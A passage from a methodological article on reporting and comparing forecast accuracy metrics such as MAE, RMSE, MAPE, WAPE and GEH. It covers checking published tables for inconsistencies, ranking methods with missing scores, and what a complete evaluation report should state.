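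Estimates of a missing MAPE are much less useful for methods with similar scores. On PEMS03, the ratios of MAE to MAPE in BasicTS+ range from 86 to 107 vehicles. STNorm, a model that replaces the road network with a form of normalisation, has the sixth-lowest MAE of the 14 models, 15.32. The median ratio of the other 13 models gives it an estimated MAPE of about 16.0%, which would be the eighth-lowest, but its actual MAPE is 14.37%, the lowest of all.

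### Checking a table against itself

The same conversions can reveal mistakes. Shao and colleagues compare three Transformers with three linear models over a horizon of 336 steps. The MAE, RMSE and WAPE columns below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them:

| Model | PEMS04 MAE | PEMS04 WAPE | MAE ÷ WAPE | ETTh2 MAE | ETTh2 RMSE | ETTh2 WAPE | MAE ÷ WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
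| Informer | 27.94 | 12.84% | 217.6 | 7.12 | 6.87 | 47.44% | 15.0 |
| Autoformer | 34.72 | 14.81% | **234.4** | 3.33 | 4.91 | 22.17% | 15.0 |
| FEDformer | 26.89 | 12.39% | 217.0 | 3.27 | 4.93 | 21.78% | 15.0 |
| Linear | 37.42 | 17.22% | 217.3 | 3.18 | 5.04 | 21.19% | 15.0 |
| DLinear | 37.51 | 17.26% | 217.3 | 3.13 | 5.00 | 20.85% | 15.0 |
| NLinear | 37.62 | 17.31% | 217.3 | 3.16 | 5.06 | 21.09% | 15.0 |

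On PEMS04, dividing MAE by WAPE gives a mean flow of about 217 vehicles for five models and 234 for Autoformer. The mean actual value doesn't depend on the model, so either Autoformer's MAE or its WAPE is wrong, or its scores cover different points. Its WAPE should be about 16.0% if the MAE is right, and its MAE should be about 32.2 if the WAPE is right. The same calculation on PEMS08 gives a mean of 239 for Autoformer and 231 for the others.

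On ETTh2, Informer has an RMSE of 6.87 and an MAE of 7.12. They can't both be right if they were computed on the same points, because RMSE can't be below MAE. The RMSE is probably the wrong one, since Informer's MAE and WAPE imply the same mean as the other five models' do. The other models' RMSEs are 1.47 to 1.60 times their MAEs, so Informer's correct RMSE may be around 11.

Shao and colleagues printed all of these values in the first version of the paper, in October 2023, and kept them in a later one. They look like ordinary mistakes and don't affect the paper's argument. Autoformer ranks third of six on PEMS04 with either correction, and Informer is last on ETTh2 on every metric. The mistakes would matter more to someone who copied only one column, because Informer's error on ETTh2 is 39% higher than FEDformer's by the printed RMSE but more than twice as high by MAE.

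A reader can catch these mistakes only because the table has three metrics. Autoformer's results would look normal without the WAPE column, and so would Informer's RMSE without the MAE column.

Printed percentages need the same check. The table lists the gap in MAE between the best Transformer and the best linear model on PEMS04 as 39.49%, but that is the gap between FEDformer and DLinear. The best linear model is Linear, and the gap between FEDformer and Linear is 39.16%.

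The implied mean should be constant within a table but can differ between tables. For PEMS04, it is about 220 vehicles in the short-horizon results, not 217, probably because 12-step and 336-step forecasts cover slightly different parts of the test period.

### Ranking three methods when one score is missing

Many readers want a single ranking, and many papers provide one by averaging each method's rank over the metrics. In this example, method A has no MAPE:

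| Method | Rank on MAE | Rank on RMSE | Rank on MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | – |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Three common ways of dealing with the blank give three different results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available ranks | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.33 | A |
| Drop MAPE for every method | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | A and B tie |
| Count the blank as the worst rank | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 | B |

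Averaging the available ranks helps A because B's average includes a weak MAPE result and A's doesn't. Dropping MAPE is fairer to A and B but removes C's only win. Counting the blank as the worst rank assumes A would have come last on MAPE.

An alternative is to try every rank that A could have had on MAPE:

| If A's rank on MAPE is | A's average | B's average | C's average | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
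| 1 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 | A |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | A |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 | B |

C is last in all three cases, whatever A's MAPE is. Whether A or B is first depends on the missing score. A is first if its MAPE is lower than B's, so a reader doesn't need the exact value to rank them.

Average ranks have problems even in a complete table. MAE and RMSE usually rank methods similarly, so errors measured in vehicles get twice the weight of percentage errors. Adding a WAPE column would count the MAE ranking twice, because WAPE ranks methods in the same order. B's lead under the worst-rank rule would then become a tie with A at 1.75, although WAPE adds no new information about how the methods compare.

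Ranks also ignore the size of the differences. On PEMS04 in BasicTS+, two models share the best MAE of 18.32, and STID, a simpler model, follows at 18.35. In a ranking, this gap of 0.03 vehicles looks the same as the gap of 1.26 between the second-worst model, at 25.30, and the worst, LightGBM, at 26.56.

### Averaging over every possible ranking

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, propose a more systematic method. They study software that processes language, where a benchmark combines tasks such as question answering and text classification, and some systems have no score on some tasks. The method uses only ranks, so it works just as well with metrics or data sets in place of tasks. For the example above, it goes as follows:

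1. Rank the methods that have a score in each column. On MAPE, C is above B.
2. List every complete ranking that keeps this order. A can be anywhere, so there are three: A–C–B, C–A–B and C–B–A.
3. For each pair, calculate the share of these rankings in which one method is above the other. A is above C in one of the three and above B in two, and C is above B in all three.
4. For each method, add up the shares of all the methods above it, over all columns. This is the expected number of methods that beat it.
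5. Sort by this total, lowest first. This last step is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

| Method | Expected number above it on MAE | On RMSE | On MAPE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 4.33 |

The method ranks A first because A wins in two of the three possible cases and the method gives each case equal weight. This ranking can be no better than the data allow.

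Listing every ranking takes too long with many methods. If none of ten methods has a score, there are 3.6 million possible rankings. Himmi and colleagues therefore derive a formula for the shares, and for an unscored and a scored method it comes down to something simple. If k methods have a score, an unscored method is equally likely to be in any of the k + 1 gaps before, between and after them. It is above the method with rank r in r of those gaps, so the share is r/(k + 1). (In their list of cases, the preprint gives a pair with two scores a 0 for a win and a 1 for a loss. This contradicts its own definition and is very probably a misprint.)

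If k of the n methods have a score in a column, adding up these shares gives the scored method with rank r an effective rank of r(n + 1)/(k + 1) and gives every unscored method the middle rank, (n + 1)/2. This stretches the ranks of the scored methods to cover the full range.

An example in the preprint's appendix makes the consequences visible. It has ten systems and four groups of tasks from XTREME, a benchmark of language tasks, and 18 of the 40 scores are missing. Higher scores are better. These are five of the ten systems:

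| System | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Sentence retrieval | Rank by mean score | Rank by Himmi's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | – | 76.3 | 93.7 | 3 | 1 |
| M3 | 89.0 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 93.3 | 6 (tie) | 2 |
| M4 | 88.3 | – | – | – | 2 | 7 |
| M5 | – | – | – | – | 10 | 6 |
| M7 | – | – | – | 92.6 | 1 | 5 |

Averaging the available scores puts M7 first. Its only score is on sentence retrieval, where scores are generally high, and two other systems beat it there. M0 has the best score on every task for which it has a score, but it ranks third because question answering lowers its average. Average forecast errors are distorted in the same way if one method has no result on the data set with the largest errors.

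Himmi's method ranks M0 first, which is more sensible. But M5 comes sixth despite having no scores, ahead of four systems with at least one. M4 is behind M5 because it came fifth of seven on classification, and the method treats a rank slightly below the middle as worse than no result. The preprint's printed ranking leaves out M6. The middle-rank rule reproduces the order of the other nine and puts M6 ninth.

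Himmi and colleagues tested their method by randomly removing some of the scores from four real benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings with those from the full data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their method agreed with the full ranking better than averaging the available scores did, by more than 0.1 in τ. The two methods ranked the same system first in only 10% of cases on GLUE, a language benchmark, and in 52% on GEM, a text generation benchmark.

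The comparison partly favours the new method. For both the new method and the mean, it compares the ranking from the incomplete table with the same method's ranking from the full table, so it measures how stable each ranking is, not whether it is correct. Stability is still useful, since the average of the available scores can change completely when one hard task is missing.

The preprint also gives a formula for the uncertainty of each pairwise comparison. With z comparisons, the margin around the share of wins is √(−ln δ / 2z), where δ is the accepted risk of error. One method is reliably better only if its share of wins exceeds 0.5 by more than the margin. For δ = 0.1 and three metrics the margin is 0.62, so even a method that wins on all three doesn't pass. The smallest result that would pass is five wins out of five. The formula also assumes independent comparisons, but MAE and RMSE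 on one data set are far from independent because they summarise the same errors. Ranking methods by three metrics on one data set is therefore not a statistical test, even if the table has no blanks.

### Rules for failed runs

When benchmark designers expect missing results, they can state in advance how they will treat them. *HandWorldBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models that generate videos of hands handling objects, using 500 test cases and 17 metrics, not all of which suit every case. Its rules distinguish two situations that would both appear as a dash in a table.

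Sometimes a metric doesn't apply to a case. One metric measures whether a human hand looks anatomically plausible, so it covers only the 322 cases with human hands. The reference data determine which cases count, and every model is scored on the same ones. A model can also fail to produce something that a metric needs. If a required hand isn't detectable in the video, the hand-position metric gives it zero credit instead of skipping it.

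In traffic forecasting, the actual values should determine the mask, so that it is identical for every method, and a missing forecast for a scored point should count against the method. A benchmark can easily give a missing forecast zero credit when scores run from 0 to 1, but MAE has no maximum, so the benchmark has to choose how large an error to assign.

Restricting a metric to the cases where it applies can leave very few cases. Only 22 of the 500 cases test whether a model remembers how an object looked before it was hidden. The overall score weights six groups of metrics equally, and the metric for this is one of two in its group, so those 22 cases determine a twelfth of the score. They account for half of the winner's 3.3-point lead over the runner-up. Wang and colleagues report that the winner stayed the same under the other weightings they tried.

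scoringutils' *Handling missing forecasts*, the guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, lists several options for gaps. Its example has four models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths. One doesn't forecast cases at all, and another misses some of the deaths. The guide advises users to find out where the gaps are before choosing a rule, since a model may not cover a target by design or may simply have missed a deadline.

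Users can keep only the targets that every model covers. In the example this removes all the forecasts of cases, because one specialised model doesn't make them. They can also compare each pair of models on the targets that both cover, but the results may contradict each other. If A beats B on one data set, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, the comparisons don't identify a best method.

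The other options fill each gap with the worst score of any model on that target, a baseline's score, or the average score of the other models. The software marks the filled-in scores so users can find them later. scoringutils calls the baseline a reasonable default but adds that the best way to choose one needs more research.

The choice makes a big difference for STEP, which has no results for two of the six traffic data sets in BasicTS+, PEMS03 and PEMS07. This table applies the rules to the average WAPE over the data sets:

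| Rule for STEP's two missing data sets | STEP's average WAPE | Rank among 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average the four data sets it has | 5.45% | 1 |
| Use only those four for every model | 5.45% | 1 |
| Fill with the scores of DCRNN | 6.25% | 4 |
| Fill with the average of the other 14 models | 6.35% | 5 |
| Fill with the worst score of any model | 7.18% | 12 |

The first two rows have the same WAPE but imply different leads. STEP and D²STGNN, the next-best model, are tied on the four data sets that both have, each averaging about 5.45%. STEP seems to be well ahead in the first row because D²STGNN averages 6.08% over all six data sets. That apparent lead comes mainly from STEP having no result for PEMS03, where D²STGNN has its highest WAPE, 8.42%.

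scoringutils describes the average as the mildest of the penalties, but here the baseline is milder. DCRNN is better than the average model on both missing data sets, partly because LightGBM and N-BEATS do very badly on them.

The right rule depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether STEP's design is accurate should compare it with the other models on the four shared data sets. A road agency with 883 sensors needs a model that runs on its network, and if STEP can't, even twelfth place ranks it too high for that agency. Shao and colleagues don't explain STEP's missing scores, so readers can't tell from the results whether it can run on a network that size.

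### When bad scores are more likely to be missing

All these rules work best when a score's absence is unrelated to how good it was. Himmi's method assumes this by treating every position of an unscored method as equally likely, and the experiments that support it removed scores at random. But if authors tend to leave out a metric on which a method did badly, a blank is evidence of a bad score. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

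In the example with methods A, B and C, A's rank on MAPE could be 1, 2 or 3. Without further information, each has a probability of one third, and A is the best method overall with a probability of two thirds. Now suppose that authors leave out one score in ten when a method ranks first or second, and one in two when it ranks last. The probability that A was last on MAPE, given that the score is missing, is then

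0.5 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 71%.

So B is probably the best method, although averaging the available ranks and Himmi's method both still put A first.

Filling in the worst rank gives the right winner here, but it would be unfair to a method whose score is missing for a harmless reason. If A's score is missing only because an older paper didn't print MAPE, the worst-rank rule is wrong two times out of three.

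Dropping every incomplete column can also bias the comparison, even though all methods lose the same metric. If a method's missing score is weak, dropping that column favors the method. An author could remove any metric from such a comparison by leaving out a single score.

The effect can be large when there are many methods. With ten of them, Himmi's method counts each blank as rank 5.5. If authors leave out only ranks from the bottom half, 6 to 10, the omitted ranks average 8. The average rank of a method with blanks in half of its columns would then be 1.25 places too good, which can be enough to move it ahead of several methods with similar averages.

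Adding more tables doesn't correct the ranking if bad scores are more likely to be missing. The errors from filling in the blanks then all go in the same direction, so a larger collection of papers only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. If scores are missing at random, these errors tend to cancel out as the number of columns grows.

A reader usually can't tell from the remaining numbers why a value is missing. If A has a good MAE and RMSE but no MAPE, the author may have hidden a bad result, or the source may never have reported the metric. The reason for the blank is better evidence than the other scores. A run that failed for lack of memory probably depended on the number of sensors and not on the model's accuracy, so giving the method the middle rank or comparing methods on shared data sets is defensible. A single missing MAPE in a row that the authors computed themselves is harder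 to justify, and a cautious reader would assume that it was worse than the other scores suggest.

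## What existing standards ask for and what a complete report contains

An author can spare readers most of this guesswork by stating about a dozen facts about how the scores were produced. Transport has written rules on reporting accuracy, but they are for road agencies and the people who build planning models. Researchers who publish on short-term traffic or demand forecasting mostly follow the habits of earlier papers.

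### Rules for transport agencies

The US National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020) covers forecasts that agencies make years before a road project opens. Agencies often lose these forecasts because projects take so long and staff leave. The research team recommends that agencies archive each forecast, compare it with the traffic later observed, and periodically report the accuracy in three parts. One part is a summary of about four pages with the overall distribution of errors. The National Academies also expect agencies to use the results to estimate the uncertainty of new forecasts and improve their models.

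The team's own results show why such a summary has to state its formula and its averaging. It collected forecasts and later traffic counts for 1,291 road projects in the US and Europe, and found that actual daily traffic was typically about 6% below the forecast. The National Academies give four versions of that figure, each based on the percentage difference between the actual traffic and the forecast:

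| | Average over road segments | Average over projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.65% | −5.6% |
| Median difference | −5.5% | −7.5% |

Three of the figures show that forecasts were too high, while the fourth suggests that they were slightly too low. The percentage is relative to the forecast, so actual traffic can fall short by at most 100% but can exceed the forecast by any amount. A few segments with far more traffic than expected can therefore raise the mean without moving the median. An agency that published only "+0.65%" would give the wrong impression, even though the number is correct.

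The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026) covers models that estimate which roads drivers will use. It includes validation criteria for traffic flows, turning movements and journey times, and describes the validation report a modeller should write. But these criteria concern how well a model reproduces existing traffic, and the unit explicitly excludes advice on preparing forecasts.

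Australia's transport planning guidelines, ATAP, also compare modelled with observed flows, and define two metrics that papers on short-term forecasting seldom use. One is the GEH statistic. For a modelled flow V₁ and an observed flow V₂, both in vehicles per hour,

GEH = √[ (V₂ − V₁)² / (0.5 × (V₁ + V₂)) ].

GEH is a compromise between an absolute and a percentage error. In the first section's example, after conversion to hourly flows, a forecast of 190 vehicles for an actual count of 200 has a GEH of 2.5, and a forecast of 8 for an actual count of 2 has a GEH of 9.3. The second error is nearly four times as large as the first by GEH, 60 times as large by percentage error, and smaller in vehicles. If the actual count is zero and the forecast is 3, the GEH is 8.5, so the statistic needs a mask only when both values are zero.

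The units matter more for GEH than for MAPE. Without the conversion to hourly flows, the three values would be 0.7, 2.7 and 2.4, all lower by a factor of √12. A researcher who applied a limit meant for hourly flows to five-minute counts would accept far larger errors than intended.

The other metric is the percentage RMSE, which divides the RMSE by the mean observed flow, much as WAPE does with the MAE. ATAP's formula divides the sum of squared errors by one less than the number of count locations. For the five vehicle counts, this gives 10.7%, compared with 9.6% for the usual division by the number of points. The difference would be negligible on a test set with millions of points, but a planning model may have only a few dozen count locations.

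ATAP also asks modellers to plot modelled against observed flows, draw the line where the two are equal, and report R² for each plot. The line is needed if R² is the squared correlation, because a model that predicted exactly twice every observed flow would still have an R² of 1.

None of these documents is written for researchers publishing on short-term forecasting. In forecasting more broadly, Hewamalage and colleagues write that no generally accepted standard suits every evaluation, and that this has greatly harmed progress in machine learning for forecasting. They regularly see papers in leading venues that compute MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, apparently because researchers take it for a generic error measure for time series.

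### The items of a complete report

A complete report removes the ambiguities that make published scores hard to compare. The examples below are for a forecast of taxi demand.

| Item | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Trips that start in each grid cell | Comparing errors for two different quantities |
| Formula | MAPE as a percentage, mean error as forecast minus actual | Reading a ratio of 0.10 as 0.10% |
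| Units | Trips per cell per half hour | Taking an error in standard deviations for one in trips |
| Mask | MAPE omits actual values of zero, MAE omits nothing | Blaming the model for a difference in masks |
| Scored points for each metric | 1,146,000 for MAE and 541,380 for MAPE | Assuming that both metrics cover the same points |
| Order of averaging | All points pooled, square root taken last | Comparing a pooled RMSE with an average over sensors |
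| Horizons | Average of steps 1 to 6, plus steps 1, 3 and 6 | Taking an average for the error at the last step |
| Training loss | Absolute error for every model | Crediting a model's design with a gain from its loss |
| Runs and spread | Mean and standard deviation of three runs | Treating one lucky run as typical |
| Source of each row | Own run, or copied from a named paper | Counting one old result several times |
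| Reason for each blank | Out of memory with 16 GB | Reading a failed run as a metric that doesn't apply |
| Forecast files | One file per model and run | Being limited to the authors' choice of metrics |

The target is easy to overlook in retail, where a model usually forecasts sales but planners want to know demand. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, notes that sales can be lower than demand when a medicine is out of stock. It therefore labels a zero on a normal trading day differently from a zero caused by a stockout, a closed outlet or an incomplete data feed.

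A report should state the order of subtraction in its mean error formula. Kazemzadeh and Naderi subtract the actual value from the forecast, so a positive mean error means the forecasts are too high on average. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos subtract the forecast from the actual value, so it means the forecasts are too low. Unless the report states its convention, readers can't tell which of these a mean error of +3 means.

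Which model looks better can depend on the forecast horizon. On PEMS04, Ghaffari and colleagues report that their model SAGT and the older TESTAM are practically tied at three steps ahead, with MAEs of 17.97 and 18.04. At 12 steps, TESTAM is clearly ahead, with an MAE of 19.79 against 20.37. Its average over all 12 steps is slightly lower (18.73 against 18.89), but the average doesn't show that this lead comes from the longer horizons.

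### A fixed set of points for each metric

*HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example of fixing the scored points. The method first forecasts a series from outside information, such as the calendar or the weather, then adapts a pre-trained model to forecast the remainder. The paper compares it with ten neural networks on six data sets of sales, electricity prices and electricity load.

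Each metric has its own list of scored points, which is the same for every model. On the Favorita data (daily sales of 33 product families in six shops), MASE covers 189 of the 198 series because the other nine have no usable MASE denominator. Zhang and colleagues don't add a small constant to make MASE computable for these nine series, but they still forecast them and include them in MAPE wherever actual sales are above zero.

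The actual values and the training data determine which points count, regardless of any model's forecasts. If a model has no forecast for any one of these points, the whole evaluation fails its check. Evaluations more often match forecasts to actual values and keep only the rows present in both, which drops missing forecasts without warning. Suppose a model has an absolute error of 5 on each of 90 easy points and 30 on each of 10 hard ones, for an MAE of 7.5. If it crashed on the hard points and the program dropped them, its MAE would be 5.

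The scores also exclude the shops' four Christmas days, because the data contain no record of them. These days account for 792 missing values (198 series times four days), a quarter of them in the test period.

The report's choice of metrics is less complete. HopFormer forecasts the median, which suits MASE, while six of the ten rival networks were trained on squared error, so their forecasts estimate the mean. Zhang and colleagues disclose these training losses but report only MASE and MAPE, neither of which suits forecasts of the mean. An RMSSE column would have shown how much of HopFormer's lead on some data sets comes from this mismatch.

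### Averages and spread

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues state in one sentence that they average the errors over the steps of each forecast, then over the series, then over the forecast start dates, and finally over the training runs. Every series therefore has the same weight, regardless of how much it sells.

They also score each training run separately instead of averaging the forecasts of several runs and scoring the result. Averaged forecasts are usually more accurate. If the actual value is 10 and two runs forecast 8 and 12, each has an error of 2, but their average has an error of zero. A table that scored one model on averaged forecasts and the others on single runs would usually give the first model an unfair advantage.

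A report also needs to explain what a "±" after a score measures. HopFormer's MASE on the electricity prices is 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across three training runs and 0.411 across the 366 days on which forecasts start. Either standard deviation could correctly follow the "±", though neither is a margin of error for the average. The first means that retraining the model hardly changes the score, and the second means that some days are much harder to forecast than others.

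Some models give the same forecast every time, so they have no spread across runs to report. Zhang and colleagues print "n/a" for these, with a note that it does not mean zero, and use a dash for evaluations they did not complete.

### Reasons for blanks and undefined values

Two of the baselines planned for the HopFormer paper have no results because AutoARIMA had not converged and the team postponed TimesNet for lack of resources. A sentence explaining each omission is enough to show readers that neither model was left out because of its accuracy.

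Zhang and colleagues also prevent missing results from making HopFormer look better in the significance tests. When a paper tests many differences between models, some will appear significant by chance, so researchers apply a stricter threshold when they make more comparisons. Zhang and colleagues planned 252 comparisons, covering 18 baselines, seven data sets and two metrics. Only 148 were possible, but the correction still assumes 252, so dropping a baseline can't turn a doubtful result into a significant one.

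A report that followed Kazemzadeh and Naderi's rule for undefined values might state, "WAPE is undefined for 12 of 4,000 series because they had no sales in the test month, and the average covers the other 3,988." Their design also includes missing forecasts in the results, along with every case where the system used a simpler backup method. Kazemzadeh and Naderi argue that errors from successful runs alone don't describe the service that planners receive.

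These rules have not yet been tested in practice. The design's only data are a synthetic panel of 30 series in which daily sales range from 16 to 268 units, so no percentage error in it can be undefined. Kazemzadeh and Naderi are similarly candid about their early experiments. They publish the MAPE of 10.09% but don't count it as evidence of accuracy, partly because one of the model's inputs included the sales it was supposed to forecast.

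### A sample row

The following row is invented, but it uses the dimensions of the New York taxi data, with 200 grid cells and half-hour steps. The test period is 20 days.

| Method | MAE (main metric)ᵃ | RMSEᵃ | MAPEᵇ | Mean errorᶜ | MAE, 800-cell gridᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A* | 5.20 ± 0.06 | 12.90 ± 0.21 | 36.5 ± 0.8% | −0.42 ± 0.15 | out of memory |

\* We ran the public code with its published settings and trained the model on absolute error. The figures are the mean and standard deviation of three training runs. The original paper does not use these data. Forecasts from all three runs are in the online supplement.

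ᵃ Trips per cell per half hour, pooled over 1,146,000 points (955 start times, six horizons from 30 minutes to three hours, and 200 cells). We mask nothing, because a zero means that there were no trips. The mean actual value is 38.8.

ᵇ Over the 541,380 points with at least one trip. The other 604,620 are zeros.

ᶜ Forecast minus actual value, over the same points as MAE. A negative figure means that forecasts are too low on average.

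ᵈ The model exceeded 16 GB of memory even with one sample per batch.

Readers can calculate the WAPE from this row as 5.20 / 38.8, or 13.4%, so it doesn't need its own column. The RMSE is 2.5 times the MAE, which suggests occasional large misses. The MAPE leaves out the empty cells, which are more than half of the points. The result for the larger grid is blank because the model needed more memory than that hardware had, so a team with more memory could fill it in.

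If Model A's scores came from another paper, the first note would name that paper and confirm that it used the same horizons, mask and test period. If any of these differed, the row could still appear, but outside the ranking. Ghaffari and colleagues leave GC-MoE out of their ranking for a different reason. It combines three separately trained forecasters, and they consider a comparison with single models misleading, so they print its scores with a dagger.

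### The cost of reporting more

Page limits are a weak reason to leave out the usual metrics. The main results table of Ghaffari and colleagues has 12 rows, six data sets and three metrics, with a standard deviation for each score, for a total of 432 numbers. Notes like those above would take perhaps 150 words, most of which apply to the whole table. Longer material can go in an appendix, similar to how the National Academies recommend a four-page summary alongside other components.

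Repeating training runs and re-running baselines takes much more computing time than calculating the metrics. A small team may reasonably train the slowest model only once, provided the table marks that row as a single run. Releasing the forecasts saves other teams from repeating the work. One model's forecasts for PEMS04 take up about 50 megabytes, so three runs of nine models would need only about 1.35 gigabytes.

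Private data are a more serious obstacle, since an accurate forecast of a company's sales nearly reveals the sales. One partial solution is to multiply all actual values and forecasts by the same secret number. This leaves MAPE, WAPE and the ratio between any two models' MAEs unchanged, but a competitor could still see when sales rose and fell.

A table of sums reveals less than the individual forecasts. For each model, it would divide the test points into bands by actual value, such as 0, 1–9, 10–99 and 100 or more. Each band would have the number of points, the sum of the actual values, and the sums of the errors, absolute errors, squared errors and, except in the zero band, absolute percentage errors. Readers can use these to calculate MAE, RMSE, WAPE, MAPE and the mean error exactly, with or without the zeros, or for busy periods only. They could also see whether a model does badly at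 low values, which the usual metrics don't show. They couldn't calculate MASE, which also needs data from the training period, or break the errors down by horizon.

### Naming the main metric in advance

Reporting more metrics gives authors more chances to find one on which their model wins. If two models each have an even chance of winning on any metric, a given model wins on at least one of three independent metrics 87.5% of the time. MAE, RMSE and MAPE usually rank the two models the same way, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 50%. Multiple data sets give authors even more chances. With one metric and six independent data sets, the chance of at least one win is 98.4%.

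It is better to report all the usual metrics, and to name one as the main metric before seeing the test results, than to report fewer. The claim that a model is better then depends on the main metric, and the others show the model's strengths and weaknesses. When a paper reports only two metrics, its authors could have calculated five and printed the best two. Readers would then see the model win on both without knowing about the other three.

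On electricity prices, HopFormer has a much lower MASE than TFT, an older neural network (0.524 against 0.737), but TFT has a slightly lower MAPE (33.3% against 34.4%). Either team could therefore claim a win by choosing the metric after the test. The case for MASE is strong here because prices can be close to zero and the MAPE varies widely from day to day, with a standard deviation of 162 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also chose every model's settings by its MASE on the validation data, which in effect committed them to MASE before the test.

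Authors who commit to a metric can still choose which results to show. Zhang and colleagues admit that they narrowed their main results after seeing them. The main table covers four data sets, and HopFormer has the lowest MASE on three. The two data sets in the appendix are both synthetic sales data, and HopFormer comes eighth of 11 models on one and last on the other. The appendix also has results for Chronos-2, a pre-trained forecasting model that has a lower MASE than HopFormer on three of the four data sets where both have results. Zhang and colleagues disclose all of this and still count the synthetic sales data in their overall averages, but someone who looks only at the main table will get too favorable an impression of HopFormer.

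A plan made in advance should fix the data sets, baselines, masks and averaging as well as the main metric. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's protocol fixes these before the final test, and it requires fresh test data if the results lead to a redesign of the model. Competitions have an advantage because the organisers choose the metric. In M5, they scored every team by the same weighted RMSSE.

Researchers writing an ordinary paper can publish a dated plan, but the plan is weaker evidence when the test data have been public for years. Anyone who works with PEMS04 can look up which kinds of models do well on it, and on which metric, before writing the plan. For road traffic, freezing the model and scoring it on readings the sensors record afterwards is a more convincing test.

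The main metric should also suit how the forecast will be used, such as RMSSE for a shop that needs the average demand, or MAE for a navigation service that wants to be close most of the time. If the intended user is unknown, MAE is a reasonable default for traffic, with RMSE reported beside it.
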